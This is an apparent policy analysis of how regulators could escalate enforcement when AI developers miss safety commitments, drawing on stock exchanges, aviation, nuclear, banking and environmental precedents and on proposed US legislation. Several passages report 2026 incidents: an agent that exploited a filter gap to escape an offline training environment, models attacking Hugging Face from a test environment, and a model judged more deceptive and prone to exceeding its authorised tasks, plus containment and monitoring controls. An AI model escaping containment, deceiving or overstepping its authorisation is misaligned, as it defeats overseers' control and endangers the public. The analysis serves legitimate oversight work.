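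A late filer has 60 days to submit its plan, according to a securities order reproduced by Justia (2016). Because the 180 days run from the due date, a company that takes all 60 to submit its plan has at most 120 left to finish the accounts. If the staff decide the plan does not justify more time, they start the delisting process. This regime suits a missing safety report better than a missing safeguard, because investors can trade cautiously while accounts are late, but the public cannot protect itself from a model it knows nothing about.

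Nasdaq is stricter with companies that fall out of compliance again. Its Rule 5815 provides for a year of monitoring after a company has needed a hearing panel's help to return to compliance. If the company files late again during that year, it cannot submit a new plan. Nasdaq instead issues a delisting decision, which the company can contest at another hearing.

A similar rule applies to companies whose share price falls too low. A company can raise its price overnight with a reverse split, which merges several shares into one and leaves the business unchanged. If the price drops below the minimum again within a year of the split, the company faces delisting without a new grace period, the National Law Review reports. Even the first shortfall counts as repaired only once the price has stayed above the minimum for at least ten business days in a row. An overseer of AI developers could likewise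 require a new safeguard to keep working over time, since it might work on the day of the inspection and fail a week later.

Under Nasdaq's older rules, if a company missed its annual meeting while carrying out an approved plan to file a late report, the staff had to begin delisting it for both failures, even though it still had time to file the report. The SEC, which oversees US stock exchanges, described this in an order on Nasdaq's proposal to let such companies submit a plan for the missed meeting too. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could lose its remaining time to finish a safety test because it posted an unrelated document late.

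The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) put a different kind of pressure on Boeing after a panel blew off a 737 MAX 9 in flight on 5 January 2024. Later that month it barred Boeing from expanding MAX production, which in practice capped it at 38 aircraft a month. On 28 February it gave the company 90 days to produce a plan to fix its quality problems. Boeing presented the plan on 30 May. It covered matters such as staff training and defects from suppliers, along with six measures of production quality for the FAA to track.

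The FAA kept the cap in place after receiving the plan. It allowed an increase to 42 aircraft a month only in October 2025, more than sixteen months later, after its inspectors had reviewed the production lines. Boeing therefore had a commercial reason to carry out the plan, which the FRONTIER Act would not give an AI developer. The cap had little effect for much of 2024, when factory problems and a strike kept Boeing below 38 aircraft a month, but it began to limit production once Boeing could build more.

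An AI overseer could copy this by limiting a model's growth instead of withdrawing it. Until a verifier confirms the repair, a developer with a weak safeguard might keep its current customers but add no new ones, or keep using a model internally without giving it more computing power. That would suit a defect that becomes more dangerous as use grows, but not a model that could help a single user build a weapon.

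### Repairs that OpenAI imposed on itself

OpenAI stopped parts of its own work several times in 2026 and chose the conditions for restarting. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that the company's upcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level for hacking. Axios reported a two-week pause in some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI said it was securing its research environments and expanding its monitoring of models' written reasoning.

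Thirty-three days later, on 20 September, another model escaped containment during a training run. The agent was supposed to search an offline copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a system can look up and used it to reach a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of those models with tools.

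The company required itself to confirm that the gap was closed and to red-team the system further before restarting. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that it also promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Confirming that the gap is closed is a reasonable test of completion, but the other two conditions leave open how much testing or confidence would be enough.

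OpenAI's account of the cause was more useful. OpenAI said its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Patching the filter would have fixed only the gap the agent had found. When training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, OpenAI had moved it to offline environments, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). This addresses the deeper cause because it removes the connection the filter was supposed to control.

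OpenAI later added further controls. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, says that the company's strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), the system automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. An outside verifier could test the automatic stop by staging an escape attempt, and the 35-second claim by timing how long a halt takes after an order.

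But OpenAI itself judged whether it had met its conditions. Under its Preparedness Framework, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision (OpenAI). On 28 September, three days before the restart, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described a full safety case as something to work towards. An overseer could have asked to see the structured documentation before training resumed.

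The company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. This is how a promised evaluation should work, since the test came before the release and the result changed the decision. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If OpenAI had published a pass mark before the tests, outsiders could have checked whether the new model met the standard that GPT-6.1 had missed.

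## Escalating review and sanctions

If a developer has not finished the repair when the cure period ends, the overseer needs a stronger response. Another reminder gives the developer little reason to hurry, but the maximum fine may be excessive for a late document. The best-known theory of how to escalate from reminders to severe penalties comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite.

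### Persuasion first, with a severe sanction in reserve

Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a regulator should start with persuasion, get tougher if the firm does not cooperate, and return to leniency when it does. They draw the responses as a pyramid. Most cases should end at the wide base, where the regulator explains the rule and asks the firm to comply. The higher levels are, in order, a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspension of the firm's licence and loss of the licence.

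The order matters because firms break rules for different reasons, and a regulator usually can't tell at first which reason applies. Some managers misunderstood the rule and will fix the problem once they know about it. Punishing them immediately wastes money and may make them resentful enough to do only the minimum afterward. Other managers have calculated that breaking the rule is profitable, and persuasion will not change their minds. Starting gently and then escalating deals with both groups, and a firm that has ignored two warnings will find it harder to call the penalty unfair.

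The severe sanction makes the mild ones effective. Complying is cheaper for a developer when qS is greater than C, where C is the cost of complying, S is the cost of the next sanction and q is the chance that the overseer will impose it. If the developer in the earlier example had to take its untested model offline for a 14-day test, compliance would cost $2.8 million. A $1 million fine would not change the decision even if it were certain. A 30-day suspension would cost $6 million, so the threat works if the developer thinks the chance of suspension is more than 47%.

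US state AI laws lack the upper levels of the enforcement pyramid. The heaviest sanction in SB 53 is a civil penalty, and AI developers have no licence that a state could revoke. A state that wants to restrict a model has to use other laws, as California did in November when it asked a court for an injunction against OpenAI. The European Commission, by contrast, can restrict a model's access to the market.

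Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules, the regulator approves them and the state punishes violations. SB 53 is similar but doesn't require approval, so California can make a developer follow its own framework but cannot reject a weak one.

### Objections and tests

Critics doubt that regulators will move up the pyramid. Each step takes staff time and may provoke a lawsuit, and officials who have spent months persuading a firm may not want to admit that they failed. If firms notice this reluctance, q falls towards zero and even a drastic sanction loses its effect. Supporters can reply that a regulator should announce in advance what triggers each step, so that it has to explain any failure to act.

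Firms may also misread what the regulator is doing. *Responsive Regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority* (Mascini and Van Wijk, 2009) found that food-safety inspectors disagreed about how strict to be, and that businesses tended to find them more coercive than they meant to be. An AI developer might hear from three state attorneys general and a federal department about the same lapse, which would make confusion more likely. Each notice could reduce that confusion by stating the next step, its date and how the developer can avoid it.

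Another objection is that competition or a company's culture can influence a firm more than the regulator's behaviour does, as Baldwin and Black point out in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008). Anthropic blamed competition when it dropped its commitment to pause, and friendly persuasion would not have slowed its rivals. A regulator can help by enforcing the same duty against all the leading developers at once, so that the first to comply does not lose customers to the others.

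Baldwin and Black also warn that gradual escalation may be unworkable when the risk is catastrophic. A regulator learns whether persuasion works by trying it, which is acceptable for a late report but not for a model that could help someone release a virus. Ayres and Braithwaite's theory can accommodate such cases if the regulator skips the lower steps, but someone then has to decide which cases qualify.

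Evidence on whether responsive regulation improves compliance is mixed. In *Testing Responsive Regulation in Regulatory Enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker (2009) used a survey of large Australian businesses about their dealings with the country's competition and consumer regulator. They separated two ideas that the theory combines, that the regulator should match its response to the firm's behaviour step by step and that it should treat the firm in a way that repairs the relationship. The results only partly supported the theory. Firms described both the regulator's conduct and their own, so resentment of an investigation may have affected their answers about both.

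An earlier study of Australian nursing homes, Makkai and Braithwaite's *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (1994), is more encouraging. Compliance improved after visits by inspectors who believed in expressing clear disapproval while treating managers with respect, and worsened after visits by inspectors who stigmatised them. But Braithwaite helped create the theory it tested, and nursing homes have much less money and legal help to resist a regulator than AI companies do. The studies support being civil to developers more strongly than they support any particular number of warnings.

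### Fixed triggers at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has tried to take much of the discretion out of escalation. Since 2000 it has used a table called the Action Matrix to decide how closely to inspect each reactor. Operators report performance measures, and inspectors rate the problems they find. Every result gets a colour, from green for very low safety significance through white and yellow to red.

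One measure counts unplanned emergency shutdowns for every 7,000 hours of operation, or a little under ten months. Up to three is green, more than three is white, more than six is yellow and more than 25 is red. The colours determine the reactor's column.

| Column | What puts a reactor there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee response | All results are green | Carries out routine inspections |
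| 2. Regulatory response | One or two white results | Checks that the operator found the cause and fixed it |
| 3. Degraded performance | One yellow result, or three white results in related areas | Also investigates for itself how far the problem extends |
| 4. Multiple or repetitive degraded cornerstone | One red result, several yellow results, or a column 3 problem that persists | Sends a large team to examine management and safety culture across the plant |
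| 5. Unacceptable performance | The NRC no longer trusts the operator to run the reactor safely | Does not allow the reactor to operate |

Arkansas Nuclear One, a plant with two reactors, is an example of this process. In 2013 a crane assembly collapsed and dropped a generator part weighing about 500 tons, killing a worker. The NRC issued yellow findings for the accident and for weaknesses in flood protection, and moved both reactors to column 4 in 2015. After a large inspection and a long list of repairs, the plant returned to column 1 in 2018. The reactors could keep operating throughout. An AI overseer could also increase its scrutiny of a developer without shutting down all of its models.

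Most of the extra inspection in columns 2 to 4 tests the operator's explanation of the problem. In column 2 the NRC mainly reviews the operator's analysis, while in column 3 it no longer relies on that analysis alone. This is a sensible use of a small staff's time, because a developer that diagnoses its first lapse honestly needs less checking than one whose diagnosis was wrong.

Fixed triggers respond only to what someone measures. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had been in column 1, found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. A regulator can also relax the triggers, as the NRC did in the mid-2010s when it raised the number of white results that lead to column 3 from two to three.

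### The warnings Silicon Valley Bank never fixed

Bank supervisors had more discretion than the NRC, and at Silicon Valley Bank they used it to wait. The Federal Reserve examined its own failure in *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. When the bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. A finding is a written instruction to correct a weakness, much like a notice of noncompliance.

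Supervisors had identified several of the bank's main problems well before it failed. In November 2021 they issued six findings about how it managed its liquidity (its ability to pay depositors who wanted their money back). In May 2022 they issued three more about its board, risk management and internal audit. They downgraded the bank that August and decided to address its weaknesses in a single memorandum of understanding, a non-public enforcement agreement. They were still preparing it about seven months later, when depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in a day.

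The supervisors did not fully see how serious the problems were. The bank had roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, which moved it to a different supervisory team and stricter rules that took effect gradually. But Barr's review found that supervisors also did too little to make the bank fix the problems they had identified. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Each extra month of gathering evidence seemed reasonable, and no rule set a deadline for acting.

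In *Bank Supervision* (2024), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later criticised the Fed's escalation procedures as unclear. It suggested that Congress consider adding triggers for early action that did not depend on a bank's capital, the cushion that absorbs losses. Since 1991 the law has required regulators to restrict banks whose capital falls below set levels, but Silicon Valley Bank's reported capital stayed above them until the bank failed. The rules let it exclude large unrealised losses on its bonds from that figure.

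A public count of overdue findings would have been a better warning. An AI overseer could require its staff to escalate, or publish their reason for not escalating, whenever a serious finding stays open past its deadline. This would let staff use their judgement in unusual cases but prevent indefinite delay. The number of open findings should not trigger a penalty by itself, because an overseer will find more problems at a developer it inspects more often.

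### When to skip the ladder

The federal FRONTIER Act, the bill that would also create licensed verifiers, would let the Secretary of Commerce act against a model without going through earlier steps if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk". The U.S. House text defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping with a weapon of mass destruction or cyber weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. "Imminent" means present or impending.

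A verifier that concludes a model poses such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. Normally, the developer would first get notice, a chance to cure the problem and a chance to be heard. If the Secretary decided the risk was too imminent for that, the order would take effect immediately, and the chance to cure would have to follow promptly. The bill does not specify how long the developer would have to cure the problem in either case.

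Allowing a cure after the halt works well when the problem is a missing safeguard. The order must state the conditions for lifting the restriction and describe any corrective action that would remove the imminent risk, so the developer knows what to fix.

Instead of halting a model entirely, the Secretary can restrict particular users, purposes or means of access, or allow the model to run only with specified safeguards. For example, an order might block a model's advanced hacking abilities but let customers keep using it for ordinary programming. An order can also cover development and internal use, which matters because the models that attacked Hugging Face in July came from a test environment. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also applies to modified versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs.

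The table follows an order served on 1 March, using the latest dates the bill allows.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The provisional order takes effect |
| 11 March | The developer's last day to request an expedited hearing |
| 10 April | The Secretary's deadline to decide, if the developer asked on 11 March |
| 15 April | The provisional order lapses after 45 days, unless a final order has replaced it |
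| 14 July | A final order issued on 15 April lapses after 90 days, unless the Secretary renews it |

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and give the developer the information behind it. The provisional order can end early because it lapses seven days after the Secretary decides the hearing request. A final order requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and each 90-day renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. The developer can apply at any time to have an order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

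The short deadlines protect developers from indefinite suspension but leave the government little room for delay. In the example, the Secretary has five days between the last date for the hearing decision and the end of the provisional order. If the decision slips to 16 April, the restriction lapses. The Secretary could not then issue a final order, which requires a provisional order still in effect, or another provisional order without materially different facts. Congress could prevent this by extending the provisional order for a few days when the hearing decision is late.

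Disobeying an order carries a penalty of up to $10 million per violation, ten times the maximum for ordinary breaches of the bill, and each day counts as a separate violation. For a company that only just counts as "very large", with $5 billion in revenue over three years, $10 million is more than twice its daily revenue. For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, it is less than a tenth of daily revenue. Such a company might pay the fine to keep operating, but the bill also directs courts to order compliance once the Attorney General shows a violation, and people who wilfully violate an order can face up to ten years in prison.

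The bill provides far fewer intermediate sanctions. If a developer's safeguards are weak but the danger is not imminent, the main sanctions are the ordinary civil penalties. The Secretary could not use an emergency order to pause the developer's next release or limit how many new users it adds. A developer could therefore go from fines to suspension with nothing in between, which may make officials reluctant to act until the case is extreme.

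### Asking a court first

Anthropic has argued since June 2026, when it set out the position in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that the government should have legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. The accompanying framework also called for penalties based on a company's global revenue that increase with repeated violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. But a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, would make the power to block a model much harder to use than it is in the FRONTIER Act.

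The draft's damage threshold is almost the same. A risk must be foreseeable and imminent and involve over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The main difference is who makes the decision. The Commerce Department would have to present its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

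| Question | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the model? | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if Commerce asks |
| When does the government have to prove its case? | At a hearing that can take place after a provisional order | Before the court issues an order |
| How much weight does the government's judgement get in court? | A court can overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or unlawful | The court decides every question "without deference" |
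| What about the cost of stopping the model? | The Secretary must lift any part of an order that is no longer needed | The court must consider harm to the developer, users and the public |

The last row has drawn particular criticism. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Nathan Calvin of Encode notes the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. A judge could consider it anyway, but if the statute mentions only the harm from a halt, the developer's lawyers can more easily argue that this harm should carry the most weight. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so if a federal petition failed, there might be no other way to stop the model.

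Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the court's role, saying that a power to halt models needs protection against abuse. Cimino compared the proposal with court orders against urgent workplace and chemical dangers, but conceded that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with a frontier model may be permanent, so the government should be able to stop the model first and argue afterwards. Mowshowitz added that even US workplace-safety law lets a court issue a temporary order without notifying the employer.

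Concern about abuse has some basis. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Egan (2026) examined the "unprecedented" export controls that the US government had placed on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models by June. Mowshowitz thinks this improvised restriction damaged relations with allies and trust in American technology, and sees it as a reason to create a formal procedure that a company can quickly challenge. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Cimino said Anthropic's proposal would leave export controls and other national security powers in place.

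A rough calculation shows why both sides have a point. If a model earns $200,000 a day, a 45-day halt costs the developer $9 million, which is worthwhile if the halt has more than a 0.9% chance of preventing a $1 billion loss. If the model earns $20 million a day, the same halt costs $900 million, and the chance has to exceed 90%. Deaths or damage far above $1 billion would lower the required chance considerably, and so would accounting for the sales that would shift to competitors. Still, mistakenly halting a widely used model could be very expensive, so the government should restrict only the dangerous use where it can.

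The FRONTIER Act has the better sequence for irreversible harm. Its weakness is that a developer generally cannot challenge a provisional order in court until a final order replaces it, except on constitutional grounds. Letting a judge review the provisional order within about a week, while it remained in force, would address much of Anthropic's concern and still let the government act without first winning a lawsuit. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the draft's limits on state law and said it would keep discussing the rules on blocking models.

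### A ladder for model developers

Most missed commitments fall between a trivial oversight and a catastrophe, and an overseer needs steps for those cases. The table adapts the NRC's approach for a developer that has missed a cure deadline. The triggers are illustrative. An overseer could apply any of these steps immediately if waiting would expose the public to serious harm.

| Step | Trigger | What changes | How the developer gets back down |
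|---|---|---|---|
| Closer reporting | The cure deadline passes with work unfinished | The developer sends weekly progress reports with supporting records | It completes the repair |
| Outside testing | Progress stops for two weeks, or the records contradict a report | A verifier tests the model and inspects the logs | The verifier confirms the repair |
| Limit on new releases | The verifier finds the repair inadequate, or the developer plans another frontier release with the breach still open | The developer can release security fixes but no new frontier model | The verifier confirms that the repair covers the next model too |
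| Restriction of the model | A late test crosses a danger threshold, or an essential safeguard is missing | The developer limits users or abilities, or withdraws the model | The safeguard passes its test and keeps working for 30 days |

Closer reporting is a small burden for a cooperative developer and shows whether it is making progress. Outside testing becomes worthwhile when the overseer no longer trusts those reports, much as the NRC starts its own investigation at column 3. Limiting new releases puts commercial pressure on the developer without affecting existing customers. Restricting the current model does affect them, so the overseer should do it because of the danger the model poses, not out of frustration with the company.

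*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes more automatic triggers, modelled on the rules that make banks hold more capital when they take more risk. The proposal covers models that developers use internally. Riskier models would require stronger controls, such as isolation from networks, access to fewer tools, slower deployment, compulsory audits and independent evaluation.

One of the measures multiplies a model's training compute by its autonomy and its reach. Autonomy and reach are each scored from 0 to 1 relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems in the industry. A powerful model in a sealed environment would score close to zero because of its small reach, so Mehta adds a minimum score for reach and recalculates the total whenever the model gains access to more systems. The Hugging Face attack shows why the minimum matters, since models can escape a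 supposedly closed environment. The relative scoring is less convincing, because a model's score falls when a rival releases a more autonomous system, even though the model has become no safer.

Another measure counts the hours experts have spent attacking the model, weighted by their independence and access. In Mehta's illustrative weights, an hour with full access to the model's internals counts as 1 and an hour with only the public interface counts as 0.2, so a fully independent team that spent 100 hours testing through the public interface would be credited with 20. Developers would then have less reason to meet an outside testing requirement with testers who have very little access. But testers can miss a flaw even after thousands of hours, just as Davis-Besse had good results despite the hole in its reactor lid.

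Mehta would base the usual level of control on results from recent weeks or months, so that a developer could not escape it with one good test. A dangerous result could still tighten the controls immediately. The same approach would suit the ladder above, where one serious finding should be enough to move a developer up, but a single week without problems should not move it back down.

The trigger for new releases matters most for developers that release models often. In the earlier xAI example, the cure period for the missing framework would have ended on 13 June 2025. Weekly reports and then outside testing could easily have taken until mid-July. xAI launched Grok 4 that month, so sanctions that escalated only on a fixed schedule might have reached the release limit too late. A rule against launching another frontier model before fixing the breach would have required xAI to finish the framework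 first.

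## How much past noncompliance should count

An overseer that handles each breach separately treats a developer's fifth late report like its first. If it also offers a cure period without penalty every time, the developer can publish late with every release and never pay a fine. Counting earlier breaches prevents this, and can also make a small fine deter much more than its amount alone would.

### Harrington's two groups

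In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington tried to explain why US firms often obeyed pollution rules even though inspections were rare and fines were low. In his model, the regulator sorts firms into a lenient group and a strict group. It rarely inspects firms in the lenient group and fines violators little or nothing, but it moves any violator it catches to the strict group. Firms there face more inspections and higher fines. A firm can return to the lenient group if an inspector finds it complying.

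Suppose complying costs a firm 10 in each period. The regulator inspects lenient firms 20% of the time and does not fine them. It inspects strict firms half the time, fines violators 12, and returns a firm to the lenient group once an inspection finds it complying. The firm treats a cost in the next period as 90% of the same cost today (a discount factor of 0.9).

In the strict group, a violator expects to pay 6 in each period, less than the 10 it would cost to comply. A firm that looked only one period ahead would therefore violate. But a firm that always violates never leaves the strict group, so its total expected cost is 6/(1 − 0.9), or 60. Its alternative is to comply until it returns to the lenient group and then violate again. If L and S are the expected total costs of this plan for a firm starting in the lenient and strict groups, then:

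L = 0.9 × (0.2S + 0.8L)

S = 10 + 0.9 × (0.5L + 0.5S)

The solution is L ≈ 25 and S ≈ 38. A firm in the strict group therefore saves about 22 by complying, because compliance gives it a 50% chance of returning to a group where violations cost little. With a single group and the same fine of 12, the regulator would have to inspect more than 83% of the time to make compliance worthwhile.

The weakness is that the same firm violates whenever it is in the lenient group, and over the long run it complies only about 29% of the time. Only a fine above 50 could deter the first breach, because the chance of an inspection in the lenient group is one in five. An AI overseer that forgives first breaches should expect some developers to commit them deliberately.

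The result also depends on how easily a compliant firm can leave the strict group. If it had only a 10% chance of leaving after an inspection, complying in that group would cost about 86 in total, and the firm would do better to violate forever and pay the fines. A developer with a permanent bad record might similarly stop trying to improve. The firm must also be patient, because with a discount factor below about 0.65 it violates in both groups. A developer that thinks the next few months will decide who leads the market could be that impatient.

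Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model on 114 students who made repeated choices for money. In one version, complying cost 200 experimental dollars and the expected fine in the strict group was only 150. The model predicts that nobody complies in the lenient group and everybody does in the strict one. Students complied 11% of the time in the lenient group and 63% in the strict one, so moving to the strict group clearly changed their behaviour but did not produce full compliance.

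High compliance does not prove that regulators are using Harrington's mechanism. *Regulatory Dealing* offers another explanation, in which an agency tolerates violations in some contexts to get more compliance in others. In *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, Friesen (2001) found that a regulator could save on inspections by moving firms into the strict group at random and releasing them only once they comply. Random audits would save an AI overseer little money, because there are few developers to inspect. They could still catch skipped tests at a developer with a clean record, which a system that waits for a first known breach would miss.

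### Accidents and deliberate breaches

An overseer often cannot tell whether a developer missed a deadline by accident. Rubinstein (1979), in *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses*, considered the same problem with taxpayers who leave income off their returns. Punishing every omission hurts honest people who forgot something, while excusing every omission encourages cheating. The authorities have to accept one of these problems if the offence can happen only once, but if people file every year, they can look at how often each person omits income.

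Suppose a careful person offends by accident in a share a of all periods. After t periods, Rubinstein's rule punishes a new offence only if the person's past rate of offending is above a plus a margin of roughly √(2a(1 − a) ln(ln t)/t). With an accident rate of 10%, the threshold is about 22% after 10 periods, 15% after 100 and 12% after 1,000. Without a margin, careful people would keep being punished for bad luck. The margin can shrink more slowly than this, but not much faster, and it must eventually disappear. If it stayed fixed, a person could cheat indefinitely at a rate equal to half the margin and almost never be punished.

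Rubinstein proved that under this rule people have no reason to cheat, but the proof assumes an endless series of periods and people who care only about their long-run average. AI developers release too few models for the proof to apply to them. A developer with two late reports in ten releases would have a late rate of 20%, so the rule would excuse a third late report, even a deliberate one. An overseer can allow for an accident rate when it deals with late paperwork, but it should not wait for a pattern of skipped biological-risk tests before acting.

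Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *On Offense History and the Theory of Deterrence*, gave a different reason to keep records. If a conviction raises the penalty for later offences, it costs the offender more than the immediate fine. Suppose a developer faces a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It has a 40% chance of getting caught now and, if caught, a 50% chance of later paying for another violation. The first breach then has an expected cost of 0.4 × ($1 million + 0.5 × $2 million), or $800,000. Without the higher maximum for later violations, it would be $400,000.

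Polinsky and Shavell's model supports rising fines less than it first appears to. Miceli (2012) points out in *Escalating Interest in Escalating Penalties* that no individual offender's fine ever rises in the model. Someone who offends twice pays the maximum both times, and only people who reach the second period with a clean record get a lower fine. The model therefore supports a discount for good behaviour more than a low fine for a first offence. In another model, from Polinsky and Rubinfeld's *A Model of Optimal Fines for Repeat Offenders*, the best fine for a second offence can be higher than the first, lower or the same, depending on what offenders gain.

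A bad record may even be a reason to lower the fine. Dana (2001), in *Rethinking the Puzzle of Escalating Penalties for Repeat Offenders*, observes that known violators are easier to catch because regulators watch them more closely. In standard theory, the right fine is the harm divided by the chance of detection. If a violation does $100 of harm and the chance of detection is 10%, the fine should be $1,000. If a bad record doubles that chance to 20%, the fine should be $500.

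Dana's argument assumes that the first fine was high enough. Polinsky and Shavell explain, in an overview republished by FindLaw, that past offences should matter only when penalties deter too little to begin with. Penalties do deter the largest AI developers too little, since $1 million was only five days' earnings from the untested model in the earlier example. So although closer monitoring after a first breach should improve deterrence, it is not a reason to cut the fine.

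Miceli's own model helps to decide when a gentle first response makes sense. Some offenders will break the rule whatever the penalty, and punishing them is costly. Starting with a low penalty saves that cost, but people whom a high penalty would have deterred will offend once. Starting high is better when the harm from those extra offences exceeds the saving. If a high penalty would deter 80% of potential offenders, starting low is worthwhile only when punishing one offender costs more than four times the harm from one offence. A late document might meet that condition if the overseer would have to sue over it, but the release of an AI model without an essential safeguard would not.

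### Repeat violators under the Clean Air Act

The best measurement of what escalating penalties achieve comes from US air pollution enforcement. The EPA divides plants into those in compliance, regular violators and "high priority violators", a label for serious or repeated violations. A Texas refinery received the label in 2011 after someone caused a leak by closing a valve that should have stayed open. When it had another small release in 2012, similar to earlier ones, regulators doubled the fine. The refinery then made two investments in pollution control and lost the label in 2013.

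Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated what would happen if fines did not escalate in this way. Their data, described in an earlier working-paper version, cover 107,705 plants in seven heavily polluting sectors from 2007 to 2013. In an average quarter, regulators inspected 8% of the plants in compliance, 23% of regular violators and 40% of high priority violators. The average fine per quarter was about $600 for a regular violator and $8,000 for a high priority one.

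The economists could not remove escalation from the real system, so they used the timing of plants' investments to infer how costly each plant found repairs, fines and the "high priority violator" label itself. They then simulated a system in which regular and high priority violators paid the same fines and the label carried no cost of its own. With total fines unchanged, damage from pollution rose by 164%. Regulators would have had to raise fines by 519% to keep pollution at its original level.

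These large effects depend heavily on differences between plants. In the working paper's simpler model, where all plants have the same costs, damage rose by only about 21%, from $1.54 million to $1.87 million per plant each quarter. Escalation sorts plants by cost without the regulator having to know those costs. Plants that can fix a problem cheaply do so while fines are low, and the others wait until the label makes delay expensive. An overseer of a dozen AI developers can examine each one's costs directly, so it would gain less from this sorting.

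The economists also found little benefit from doubling fines for high priority violators, which reduced damage by less than 3%. A plant loses the high priority label only when it has resolved every outstanding violation. For AI, this suggests that tripling a small fine matters less than inspecting repeat violators more closely until they have made repairs.

### Repeat penalties in current rules

The three state frontier-AI laws treat repetition differently, and older US regimes differ again.

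| Regime | Penalty for a repeat violation | How far back it looks |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The same maximum as for a first violation, $1 million | No look-back period |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Up to $3 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation | Not stated in the published summaries |
| Federal workplace safety law | Up to ten times the base penalty | Normally five years, under agency guidance |
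| Civil penalties from the NRC, the nuclear regulator | Up to twice the base penalty, depending on who found the violation and how well the company fixed it | Two years or two inspections, whichever is longer |

In California, the penalty depends on the "severity of the violation" (California Legislature). A court might treat a repeated breach as more severe, but SB 53 does not require it to. New York and Illinois set a higher maximum penalty for later violations than for the first, and Latham & Watkins' summary mentions no limit on how long the first violation counts. A late report in 2028 could therefore still triple the maximum penalty for a different breach in 2040.

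The maximum penalty also depends on what "subsequent" means. The Midas Project's September complaint concerned three OpenAI releases whose safety reports lacked risk tiers. Suppose the same thing happened under the Illinois law and a court found three violations. If the second and third counted as subsequent, the maximum would be $7 million. If "subsequent" meant after notice of the first violation, it would be $3 million. The second reading is fairer because a developer that has misread a duty will repeat the mistake until someone points it out, and it has that excuse only until it receives notice.

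The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) avoids most of this problem by classing a violation as repeated only if the employer has already had a final citation for substantially the same hazard. OSHA's guidance counts an earlier citation for five years from the final order or the completed repair, whichever is later. Dana lists tenfold penalties for repeat workplace violations alongside other federal laws that double or triple penalties for repeat violations, so the state AI laws are not unusually harsh.

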